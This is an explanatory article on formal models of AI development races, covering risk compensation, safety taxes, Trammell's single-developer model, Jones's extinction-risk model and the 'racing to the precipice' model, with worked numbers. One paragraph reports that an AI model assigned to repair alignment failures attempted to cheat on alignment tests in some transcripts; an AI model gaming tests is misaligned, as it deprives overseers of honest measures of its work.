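# Formal models of AI races in which safety gains are offset by greater risk-taking

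## What is a race model, and what does it mean to offset a safety gain?

Race models are mathematical descriptions of competition between AI developers, which may be companies, research teams or states. Each developer gains from being first, or from being ahead, and can get there sooner by taking more risk with a technology that could cause a disaster, for instance by escaping its makers' control. Economists and political scientists have built such models since *Racing to the Precipice* appeared in 2013. The models build on the economics of patent races, which studies companies competing to be first with an invention, and add a disaster that all the competitors share. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) identify this shared disaster as the difference between their model and earlier patent-race models.

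Race models give a reason to doubt that safer technology makes disaster less likely. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web app for exploring one of these models, illustrates the doubt with a puzzle. In it, researchers find a way to make many AI systems act on human values with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government. Several years later, the systems in use are just as risky as before. One possible explanation is that the developers offset the safety gain by building more dangerous systems.

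### A game with two developers

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes game theory as "the mathematical study of strategic decision-making". A game specifies who is choosing, what each can choose, and what each receives under every combination of choices. A developer's payoff is what it receives.

Suppose that two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 to whoever wins it safely. Each can be careful or cut corners. If both make the same choice, their odds of winning are even. A developer that cuts corners against a careful rival wins nine times in ten. But every developer that cuts corners brings its own 20% chance of disaster, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The average payoffs, A's first, are these:

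| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| A cuts corners | 72, 8 | 32, 32 |

The 72 is a 90% chance of winning times an 80% chance of no disaster, times 100. When both cut corners, the chance of no disaster falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and each gets half of 64, or 32.

If B is careful, A gets 50 by being careful and 72 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 8 by being careful and 32 by cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 32 when both could have had 50. An equilibrium is a set of choices where no developer can gain by changing only its own. The only equilibrium in this game is for both to cut corners, even though neither has made a mistake or wants a disaster.

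*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models the same incentive in a race of many rounds. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which costs something and moves a company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moves it one and a half steps. Unsafe development earns a company more within the round, whatever its rival does. At the end of the race, the winner faces a risk of a setback that has grown with every unsafe choice it made.

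The trap depends on the numbers, though. Suppose cutting corners brings a 50% chance of disaster instead of 20%. Against a careful rival, it now yields 0.9 × 0.5 × 100, or 45, which is less than the 50 from being careful, so it becomes an equilibrium for both developers to be careful. It is still an equilibrium for both to cut corners, because a developer whose rival cuts corners gets 12.5 by doing the same and only 5 by being careful. With two equilibria, the payoffs alone do not determine which one the developers will reach.

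### What safety costs, and who bears the risk

The example assumes that care slows a developer down. In practice, a developer may have to give up time, computing power or some of the finished system's abilities to make it safer, a relation usually called the safety-performance tradeoff. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model it simply in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). Each developer divides its computing power between safety and performance, and an exponent, θ, sets how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. With θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster unless the developer puts more computing power into safety. For example, odds of 9 to 1 (a 90% chance of safety) would fall to 4.5 to 1 (about 82%). With θ = 0, raising performance does not lower the odds. θ can be negative where only safe products perform well in the market, which Jensen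 and colleagues suggest may be true of self-driving cars.

Safety tax is another name for what a developer gives up by deploying a system that acts on human values instead of an equivalent one that does not. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Safety Tax*, using an openly available reasoning model. Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of a set of test questions and averaged 63.4% on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on short, flat refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8% and reasoning accuracy to 32.5%. Training on refusals with longer reasoning kept accuracy at 56.3% but left harmful answers at 30.8%. These figures come from one simple training recipe and are weak evidence about the tax on the strongest systems of 2026, but they illustrate the kind of trade-off a developer faces in a race model.

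A developer choosing from that menu does not bear all the harm that its choice may cause. In the game with the 20% risk, where both cut corners, A's carelessness lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to 64%. That destroys 16 of the prize on average, and half of that loss is B's. Economists use the word externality for harm that falls on someone other than the person choosing. The true externality is larger than 8, since a real disaster would also hurt people with no stake in the race, whose losses the table leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that developers lose only their own profits in a disaster, and they note that holding back would be easier to sustain if developers took account of losses to society.

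The externality weakens developers' incentive to limit risk, while the contest for the prize gives them a reason to go faster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the two effects separately, using an illustrative model of three developers. The model compares the probability of disaster when the three race with the probability when they follow a common rule. If development at full speed carries a 75% chance of disaster, removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap between them. If it carries a 25% chance, removing the contest first closes 69%. These shares depend on which effect is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% in the second, and the externality accounts for the rest.

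### Offsetting and its degrees

Offsetting, which most of the literature calls risk compensation, is riskier conduct in response to a safety gain. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, points out that it can cancel part of the gain, all of it, or more than all of it. Driving gives the plainest arithmetic. A driver covers 10,000 miles a year and has one accident per 100,000 miles, so 0.1 accidents a year on average. Better brakes then halve the risk per mile. What happens next depends on how far the driver goes:

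| Miles a year with the better brakes | Accidents a year | Share of the gain cancelled | Degree of offsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | none | none |
| 15,000 | 0.075 | half | partial |
| 20,000 | 0.10 | all | full |
| 30,000 | 0.15 | twice the gain | more than full |

In the last row, the brakes work as the engineers intended, but the driver has 50% more accidents than before. The driver may still be better off, because they also travel three times as much. A pedestrian on the same roads faces the extra danger without benefiting from the extra travel, which is why offsetting matters more where there is an externality.

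In the two-developer game, a single safety advance can be more than fully offset. In the version where cutting corners brings a 50% chance of disaster and both developers are careful, the chance of disaster is zero. If a safety advance reduces the 50% to 20%, it is no longer an equilibrium for both to be careful, so both cut corners and the chance of disaster rises to 36%. If they had already been cutting corners, the same advance would have lowered the chance from 75% to 36%. Whether the advance raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on whether fear of disaster was keeping the developers careful before it.

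Sam Peltzman's 1975 paper on American car safety rules introduced the idea to economics, although *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) credits Lave and Weber with first suggesting it in 1970 and Peltzman with first applying it rigorously. People who studied driving had the idea even earlier. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) reprints a passage from the late 1930s arguing that better brakes do not in themselves make driving safer, because the driver learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin of safety.

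Peltzman's driver trades safety against "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and the like. A safer car lets the driver have more intensity for the same risk. How much more the driver takes depends on preferences. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, works through a case in which the offset is full. In this case, x is the risk of an accident, S is the quality of the car's safety features, and intensity is S times x. The driver wants intensity and dislikes risk, and so picks the x that maximizes (1 − x) × Sx. That x is one half, whatever the value of S, because S scales the whole expression without moving its peak. Doubling S therefore doubles the intensity and leaves the risk unchanged. Other preferences give different results, and finding out how real drivers behave requires data.

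Offsetting is easy to confuse with crowding out, in which a developer does less safety work of its own because others have done more. For example, a government institute might begin testing AI models for dangerous abilities. If a developer then closes its own testing team, the institute has crowded out that team. If the developer keeps the team but releases a more powerful model than it otherwise would have dared to, it is offsetting the safety gain. Trammell makes this distinction and studies offsetting by itself by assuming that the developer does no safety work, so there is nothing to crowd out. Crowding out can be seen in safety budgets, but offsetting can happen while every budget stays the same.

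Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, distinguish offsetting, which occurs when an action becomes less likely to do harm, from moral hazard, which occurs when the harm shifts from the person deciding to somebody else. A driver who speeds because the brakes are better is offsetting, while one who speeds because the insurer will pay for a crash is a case of moral hazard, since insurance doesn't make speeding less dangerous. A law that capped what AI developers owe to accident victims would also create moral hazard. It would enlarge the externality, whereas better safety methods change the probability of harm without changing how it is divided.

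### Three kinds of safety progress

Safety progress can change a developer's choice in several ways, and three of them need names.

Some safety advances let developers take the same precaution with less loss of speed or performance. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They suspected that safety training damages reasoning because the training examples come from other models and read unlike anything the model being trained would write. So they had that model rephrase the examples in its own words, filtered out the failures and trained it on the rest. After ordinary training on a set of refusals, a small reasoning model scored 99.5% on safety tests, but its reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rephrased examples, it scored 96.3% on safety and 48.7% on reasoning.

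Lower hazard makes the same conduct less likely to end in disaster. The method in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is close to a pure example of lowering hazard. It adds synthetic data to developers' existing training data and needs no new algorithm. It improves the models' alignment and has only a marginal effect on their general abilities. A developer could build the same system at almost the same pace with less danger.

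Faster safety research makes a given capability safe to have sooner. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had assigned its Claude Sonnet 5 model to repair alignment failures in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the alignment tests. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full production training, had closed 72%. The tests covered a narrow set of failures, and Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of the roughly 1,600 transcripts it checked from the wider project. Each successful repair is an example of lower hazard, and finding such repairs sooner is an example of faster research.

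Even in the two-developer game, different kinds of safety gain have different effects. Lowering the hazard from 50% to 20% could lead careful developers to cut corners. Suppose instead that the risk stays at 20% but precautions become less of a handicap, so that a careful developer wins 45% of the time against a rival that cuts corners, up from 10%. Cutting corners against a careful rival is then worth 44, less than the 50 from being careful. Being careful is also better against a rival that cuts corners, by 36 to 32. Both developers are therefore careful, and the chance of disaster falls from 36% to zero.

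That favourable result arises partly because the game has only two settings. A developer that can choose any level of performance may spend the savings from cheaper precautions on extra performance, and the breakthrough in Modeling Cooperation's puzzle did make precautions cheaper. The game cannot represent faster safety research, because developers choose only once, all at the same time. That requires a model that runs through time, like Fudenberg and Koh's, in which safety advances at a steady rate and developers continually decide how fast to go. In that model, faster safety research favours pacing (advancing capability no faster than safety allows), while lower hazard favours racing.

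## Can safety work raise the risk when there is only one developer?

Safety work can raise the risk even when there is only one developer, because the developer may respond to a safety gain by taking so much more risk that disaster becomes more likely. Philip Trammell's model in *Notes on risk compensation* is the simplest in which this happens. It has a single developer, which does no safety work itself.

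### The developer's choice

People outside the developer first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer sees S and then chooses C, which represents how capable its AI is and how widely it is deployed. The AI then either causes a disaster or is safe. The chance that it is safe, which Trammell calls the probability of survival, is e^(−C/S), where e is about 2.718. For any given C above zero, more safety work makes survival more likely. Survival is certain at C = 0, but its probability falls to 37% when C equals S and to 14% when C is twice S.

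The developer has the most scope to offset safety work when it chooses C after that work is done. If it had to commit to C first, any safety work would raise the chance of survival. Real developers and safety researchers keep responding to one another with delays, so their situation lies somewhere between these two cases.

A disaster is worth 0 to the developer, and survival is worth C + k, where k is how much better the developer considers life without AI than disaster. C = 0 represents the most capable system that carries no risk, so "life without AI" can include some useful AI. The payoff is linear in C by definition, because Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer. The strong assumption is that C can rise without limit.

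The developer therefore picks C to maximize (C + k) × e^(−C/S). Adding a little capability raises the first factor by a proportion 1/(C + k) for each unit added, and lowers the second by a proportion 1/S. It pays to keep adding capability until the two are equal, which happens when C + k = S. Calculus gives the same answer: the derivative is e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S], and it is zero at

C = S − k.

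If S is less than k, even the first step isn't worth the danger, and the developer stays at C = 0. Above that point, putting S − k in place of C gives a survival probability of e^(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises whenever k is positive. With k = 1, the numbers are these:

| Safety work, S | Capability chosen, C | Chance of survival | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
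| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3.33 |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 11.41 |

As safety work increases, the chance of survival falls toward 37% but never drops below it. For example, raising S from 2 to 4 would have cut the chance of disaster from 39% to 22% if the developer had stayed at C = 1. Instead, the developer triples C, and the chance of disaster rises to 53%. The riskier conduct adds 31 percentage points of risk, about 1.8 times the 17 points that the safety work would have removed.

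The tripling comes from k. When S doubles, the developer wants C + k to double too. Because k doesn't change, C has to more than double. That raises C/S, the ratio the risk depends on.

If k is zero, the developer considers life without AI as bad as a disaster. C then equals S, so doubling S doubles C. The added risk fully offsets the safety gain, and survival is 37% at every level of safety work. If k is negative, the developer considers life without AI worse than a disaster, and safety work helps. With k = −1, survival rises from 14% at S = 1 to 22% at S = 2 and 29% at S = 4. This developer was already taking enormous risks when AI was very unsafe, so it has less reason to add to them.

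Trammell thinks a positive k is the most plausible case, and it is also when the developer is most careful. At S = 4, survival is 47% with k = 1, 37% with k = 0 and 29% with k = −1. Safety work backfires when the developer is cautious because that caution had been preventing disaster, and safety work gives the developer less reason to be cautious.

### A limit to what capability is worth

No real developer can gain without limit from more capability. Larger systems cost more to build and run, and at any given time there is some level of capability that a developer would not exceed even if there were no risk. The simplest way to add this to the model is to put a ceiling on C.

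Suppose k is still 1 and the ceiling is 3. Survival falls from 100% to 47% as S rises to 4, as before. After that, the developer has no more capability to add, so further safety work makes the same system safer. Survival rises to 69% at S = 8 and 90% at S = 30, so the graph of survival against safety work is U-shaped. Survival doesn't return to 61%, its level at S = 2, until S = 6.

Trammell acknowledges that the sudden turn at S = 4 is suspicious. The developer adds one unit of C for every unit of S up to that point and none afterwards, but one would expect safety to hold a developer back at least slightly at any level. The economist Charles Jones gives a smoother version in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines a society deciding how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a fixed yearly risk of human extinction. He assumes that people today value a year of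 life at six times what they consume in a year.

If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, Jones's problem is the same as Trammell's, with k = 6 and S equal to the growth rate divided by the yearly hazard. At a hazard of 2% a year, S is 5, which is below k, so society never switches the AI on. At 1%, S is 10, and society runs the AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold. Halving the hazard therefore raises the total risk of extinction from zero to 33%.

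A logarithm has no upper limit. Jones also tries a more risk-averse society, whose well-being can never exceed a fixed level however rich it becomes. Jones reports results for hazards of 2% and 1%, and the same formula gives the other rows here:

| Yearly hazard | Extinction risk, no limit to well-being | Years of AI use, limited well-being | Extinction risk, limited well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
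| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 0.25% | 57% | 18 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | 63% | 50 | 0.5% |

In the last two columns, society responds to every fall in the hazard by using the AI for longer, but the total risk peaks at a little over 5% and then declines. By the time the hazard has fallen to 0.5%, consumption has tripled and society already has two thirds of the extra well-being that AI could ever give it. Running the AI for longer then adds less and less, so a growing share of each further improvement goes into safety. The share is about 40% when the hazard halves from 0.5% to 0.25%, and about three quarters when it halves from 0.1% to 0.05%.

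The limit also greatly reduces the harm that offsetting can do. Without it, a safer technology can lead a society to accept a 63% chance of extinction, compared with about 5% at worst when the limit applies.

### Who is harmed

The developer gains from safety work even while the chance of survival is falling. In the first table, its expected payoff rises in every row. When S goes from 2 to 4, it could keep C at 1 for a 78% chance of a payoff of 2, worth 1.56 on average. It prefers a 47% chance of a payoff of 4, worth 1.89. A lone decision-maker who understands the risks cannot lose from a safety gain, because it can still do what it did before, and doing so is now safer.

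Better safety technology can therefore make things worse only if some of the harm falls on other people. Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, prove this for a broad class of models in which many people each choose how careful to be. Better technology always leaves everyone better off if nobody's care affects anyone else. Otherwise it can leave everyone worse off, because each person becomes less careful and this harms the others.

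Suppose an outsider in Trammell's model with one developer values life without AI at 1, as the developer does, but gets only a tenth as much from each unit of capability. As S goes from 1 to 2 to 4, the outsider's expected payoff falls from 1.00 to 0.67 to 0.61. With no ceiling on capability, the payoff does not return to 1.00 until S is nearly 17.

In Jones's model, society shares the gains equally and chooses its own level of risk, so its members willingly accept the 33% chance of extinction. In reality, far fewer people make the decisions about AI. Jones, a senior fellow at the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, says in its article *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person does.

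One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* objected that people who build AI and people who work on AI safety want much the same things, and mostly disagree about how large the danger is. Trammell replied that people who care mainly about the next few decades would be more inclined to work on capabilities than people who care about the far future, but agreed that disagreement about the facts could well be the bigger reason the two groups differ. If it is, the developer may be harming itself too, since it may be wrong about the risk it accepts.

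### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell also explains the result in terms of prices. The developer chooses between two goods, capability and survival, and more of one means less of the other. At S = 2, a developer that insists on a 61% chance of survival can have one unit of capability. At S = 4, it can have two units with the same chance of survival. Doubling the safety work therefore halves the price of capability, measured in survival given up.

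If a government improves carrot farming and makes carrots cheaper, a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes will probably buy more carrots, but may buy more potatoes, fewer, or the same number. A shopper who likes a fixed mix of both in a stew will spend some of the savings on potatoes, while one who just wants calories will switch from potatoes to carrots.

When k is zero, the developer's payoff is capability multiplied by survival. If safety work reduces the risk that comes with each gain in capability, the developer builds more capability and leaves its chance of survival unchanged. When k is positive, survival has value even without capability, which makes the two closer substitutes. The developer then responds to the same safety work by accepting a lower chance of survival in exchange for more capability. A government that wanted more capability would therefore fund safety work.

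The price interpretation requires safety work to change the survival curve in a particular way. Trammell's condition is that for any two levels of safety work, S and S′, there is a single number m such that P(C, S) = P(mC, S′) for every level of capability C, where P is the probability of survival. A developer at S′ can then have m times as much capability as a developer at S with the same chance of survival. With the curve e^(−C/S), m is S′/S.

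Other curves meet the condition too. One reader worried that e^(−C/S) starts falling as soon as C exceeds zero, although small amounts of capability ought to carry almost no risk. Trammell answered with a curve that starts out flat, 1 − C²/S. With k = 0, the developer maximizes C × (1 − C²/S) by choosing C = √(S/3), which is 1 at S = 3 and 2 at S = 12. The chance of survival is two thirds at every level of S. With k = 1, the extra risk-taking more than offsets the safety gains, and the chance of survival falls from 80% at S = 5 to 75% at S = 16.

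The condition is not quite enough. Trammell's further example, S/(C + S), meets it, but if capability has no ceiling, the developer's payoff under that curve keeps rising with C whenever S is greater than k. The developer then has no best choice of C and would push the chance of survival toward zero. The formula C = S − k applies to the original curve, not this one.

A safety gain that fails the condition can work as intended. Suppose that S is 2, k is 1, and the developer has chosen C = 1, with a 61% chance of survival. Researchers then find a method that halves the hazard for systems up to C = 1 but does nothing for more capable ones. Staying at C = 1 now gives a 78% chance of survival and an expected payoff of 1.56, while any higher C gives an expected payoff below 1.22. The developer therefore stays at C = 1 and keeps the full safety gain.

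Few safety gains can be quite like that at every level of capability. A system that carries no risk cannot be made safer, so safety work must do more for some riskier systems than for the safest ones. Near a ceiling, though, Trammell expects safety work to act more by reducing the benefit a developer must give up for a better chance of survival. The last bit of benefit there takes a huge and dangerous increase in capability, and a developer that stops just short of it gets most of the advantage from better safety.

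In Hoy and Polborn's model, technology that reduces the damage from an accident, such as seat belts and airbags, always makes people less careful. Technology that reduces the probability of an accident can make them more or less careful. Better brakes may make paying attention more worthwhile, while rumble strips at the edge of a road may make stopping for a rest seem less important. In Trammell's model, a milder disaster means a smaller k. If k falls from 1 to 0.5 while S stays at 2, the developer raises C from 1 to 1.5, and the probability of survival falls from 61% to 47%.

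### When the developer misjudges the danger

Suppose the developer no longer knows exactly how safe its AI is, and instead always believes people have done twice as much safety work as they really have. It then chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, the true chance of survival is 37% at S = 1, 22% at S = 2 and 17% at S = 4. Each figure is far lower than it would be for a well-informed developer, but more safety work still lowers survival when k is positive, leaves it unchanged when k is zero, and raises it when k is negative.

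Offsetting gets stronger when the developer overestimates how much each improvement in safety helps. Trammell models this by having the developer act as if safety work were S raised to a power z. When k = 0, a well-informed developer would offset the whole gain. If z is 2, doubling S from 1 to 2 leads the developer to quadruple C, and the chance of survival falls from 37% to 14%. If z is one half, the developer underestimates the improvement and raises C by only 41%, so the chance of survival rises to 49%.

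The worst case is when the developer believes safety has improved but it hasn't. With k = 1 and S = 2, a developer that wrongly believes S has risen to 4 will raise C from 1 to 3, and survival will fall from 61% to 22%. The developer also loses, because its expected payoff drops from 1.21 to 0.89, although it believes the payoff has risen to 1.89. Another reader of the post compared this to greenwashing and suggested telling people when a safety project has achieved much less than they think.

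### When safety work backfires

*Notes on risk compensation* gives two conditions under which greater risk-taking should typically more than offset safety gains. First, life without the system must be better than the disaster, so that k is positive. Second, the developer must be showing a lot of restraint, meaning that it gets far less from the system than it would if safety were no concern. Trammell suspected in 2024 that AI developers were not yet showing that much restraint.

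In economics, Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, had already derived precise conditions under which offsetting exceeds the safety gain in a model of accident victims. Hause also found that stronger risk aversion makes offsetting relatively larger.

Flying has probably been on both sides of the U. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made mass air travel possible, and with it mass casualties. According to Flight Safety Australia's *The year of flying dangerously*, the chance that a passenger boarding an airliner would be in a fatal crash fell from 1 in 25,000 in 1959 to 1 in 500,000 by the end of the 1960s. Yet the deadliest year for airline passengers was 1972, when 2,373 people died.

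More people flew partly for reasons other than safety, and airliners also got bigger. There were 72 crashes in 1972, down from 99 in 1948, but each killed more people on average. So the rise in deaths up to 1972 is only weak evidence of offsetting.

The other side of the U is clearer. Between 1972 and 2015, the number of passengers grew from about 360 million a year to 3.4 billion, while annual deaths fell to 560. At the 2015 death rate, about 59 of the 1972 passengers would have died. Even if safer aircraft caused all the growth in traffic, that growth offset only about a fifth of the safety gain. By then, airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. Trammell suggests that passengers would get a slightly cheaper ticket and save the few minutes spent on the safety video.

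Trammell uses heroin as an example of large restraint. It kills fewer people than alcohol because its danger keeps most people away from it. Trammell thinks that if heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would eventually kill more people than it does now.

Offsetting also takes time, which is one reason Trammell expects it to be only partial in most cases. If S rises from 2 to 4 in the model with k = 1, the probability of survival is 78% until the developer replaces its old system with a more capable one, when it falls to 47%. Measuring the effect before then would show a large improvement.

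Competition can strengthen the second condition. In a motor race, driving slightly faster may decide who wins, so a driver who holds back because of the danger often gives up a lot. Trammell thinks this partly explains why offsetting seems a bigger worry in an arms race than for a lone developer.

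## How does the "racing to the precipice" model work?

A lone developer takes risks because it wants a more capable system. A developer with rivals also takes risks because precautions take time and somebody else may finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models only this second reason. It began as a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became a journal article in 2016. Several later models of AI races extend the model or relax its assumptions.

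### The rules of the race

In the model, n developers compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each has a capability, c, which is how fast it could progress with its talent, money and other resources if it ignored safety. Each developer's c is drawn at random, independently of the others, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. Each developer then chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score wins the race.

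Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each developer values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a disaster at 0. At e = 0, a developer doesn't care whose AI succeeds. At e = 0.4, it considers a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster, and at e = 1, it considers them equally bad. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a developer would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

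The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. Full precautions always lower a developer's score by one point. If µ is 0.5, the most capable developer possible scores −0.5 with full precautions and loses to the least capable developer possible, which scores 0 with none. If µ is 10, one point is only a tenth of the range of capability, and a developer with a decent lead can take full precautions and still win.

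### If nobody knows who is strong

In the simplest case, developers don't know their own capability or their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Suppose there are five developers, µ is 2 and enmity is 1. All five start with full precautions, so each wins one race in five. If one developer lowers s by 0.01, it overtakes its strongest rival whenever that rival was ahead by less than 0.01, which has a probability of 0.01/µ, or 0.005. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win gains the developer s × e, which is 1 here. The average gain is therefore 0.005. The expected loss is 0.002, because the developer adds a 1% chance of disaster to the one race in five that it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than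 the loss, so the developer benefits from cutting precautions.

The other four can make the same calculation, so s falls for everyone. As it falls, winning becomes worth less, because careless winners often get nothing. At s = 0.4 the gain from a further cut is 0.005 × 0.4, or 0.002. That equals the cost, so nobody cuts any further. In general, the gain per unit of precaution is se/µ and the cost is 1/n. The two are equal when

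s = µ/(en),

or developers choose s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With five developers, s is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With two, s is 1 and there is no risk at all.

### If each developer knows only its own capability

A developer's carelessness harms it only if it wins the race. A developer that knows it is weak expects to win rarely, so it has less reason to be careful than a strong developer, which expects to win.

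Let x be the developer's capability. If more capable developers always have higher scores, the developer wins when all its rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). The expected loss from cutting s by a small amount, ε, is therefore ε(x/µ)^(n−1).

The gain comes from overtaking slightly more capable rivals. These rivals also take more precautions, which keeps their scores close to the developer's own. If precautions rise with capability at a rate s′, scores rise at only 1 − s′, and a cut of ε overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) higher. The chance that the strongest rival is in that range is ε(n − 1)x^(n−2)/[(1 − s′)µ^(n−1)], and beating it is worth se. Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling leaves se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′). If s is a fixed multiple of x, the solution is

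s = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1.

With two developers and the same µ and enmity as before, each developer chooses s = x/2. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its precautions average 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 33%. With five developers, s is x/5, the winner's capability averages 5/3, and the chance of disaster is 67%. In the five-developer race, a developer with the maximum capability of 2 chooses s = 0.4, the level that everyone would choose in complete ignorance, and all the others choose less.

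### If everyone knows everything

When all capabilities are public, only the top two developers matter. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these are equal, and so the leader chooses

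s = Δ/e,

or 1 if its lead is larger than e. For example, suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4. The leader takes precautions of 0.8. The runner-up would have to go down to 0.4 to win, and a 40% chance of success is worth exactly as much to it as half of the leader's 80%.

With µ = 2 and e = 1, the average lead between two developers is 2/3. If the leader could always turn its entire lead into safety, the chance of disaster would be 33%, the same as under private information. But precautions cannot exceed 1, and the lead is larger than that in one race in four. The unused part of those leads raises the risk by 8 percentage points, to 42%. With five developers, a lead that large occurs in only one race in 32, and the risk is 67% under both kinds of information.

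The formulas give these chances of disaster at full enmity:

| µ | Developers | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

### Capability, enmity and the number of developers

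A higher µ lowers the risk in all three cases, since a developer has less to gain by cutting corners when capability mostly decides the race. Near µ = 0, the only equilibrium is for everyone to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology largely determines µ, and that the best available response was to steer research toward approaches where taking risks gains a developer little. Precautions that slow a developer less have the same effect as a higher µ, because the risk depends on the size of that handicap relative to the spread of capability.

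Greater enmity raises the risk. With µ = 2 and two developers, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 33% to 19% under private information and from 42% to 23% under public information. With five developers and no information, the same reduction lowers the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

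Sharing the prize can also reduce the risk of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the public-information model a pledge that the winner will give a fixed share of its profits to good causes. Suppose that two developers with full enmity and µ = 2 pledge half, and that each considers a donation 40% as bad as a disaster. The pledge narrows the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing, so the developers behave as if enmity were 0.625. The chance of disaster falls from 42% to 28%, and each developer's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.40. If they pledge all their profits, effective enmity and the chance of disaster both fall to zero, and each developer's expected payoff is 0.60.

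Such a pledge is hard to make believable. Bova and colleagues have it take effect only if every competitor signs, so that none has to fear being the only one bound by it. They acknowledge that a winner with transformative AI might be able to disrupt any legal attempt to collect, in which case its rivals would have had no reason to be more careful during the race.

Under no information and public information, extra developers either increase the risk of disaster or leave it unchanged. With no information, each developer is less likely to win, so it suffers less from its own carelessness. With public information, the top two developers tend to be closer in capability. Under private information, extra developers increase the risk when µ is low but reduce it when µ is high. At µ = 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3% with two developers and 0.5% with five.

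The reversal happens because a race under private information is dangerous only if the winner is weak, which means every other developer is weak too. With two developers at µ = 10, anyone with a capability below 2 cuts corners on safety. Both fall below that threshold in 4% of races, and a third of those races end in disaster. With five developers, the threshold rises to 5, so each developer is more likely to cut corners. But all five fall below the threshold in only 3% of races, and a sixth of those end in disaster. Going from two developers to five lowers the risk only when µ is above about 7.3 at full enmity, or 3.8 at an enmity of 0.5.

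Armstrong and colleagues do not recommend splitting up projects on this basis. The new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capability. Otherwise, the race would become one with public information, where adding developers increases the danger. They consider mergers the most useful way to change the number of competitors.

### Is it dangerous to know who is ahead?

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that knowledge of capability raises the risk. They call this an information hazard, meaning that true information does harm. In every row of the table, the race is safest when developers know nothing about capability, and public information is never safer than private.

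That second pattern depends on high enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. With two developers, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.25, the chance of disaster is 73% under private information and 42% under public information. Under private information, a developer with the maximum capability of 0.5 chooses s = 0.4. Raising s to 0.45 would reduce its chance of winning from certainty to one half, because a less capable rival also uses most of its capability on precautions and scores only slightly less. Under public information, the leader can see how much care it can take and still win, and a runner-up with little enmity is fairly content to let it win.

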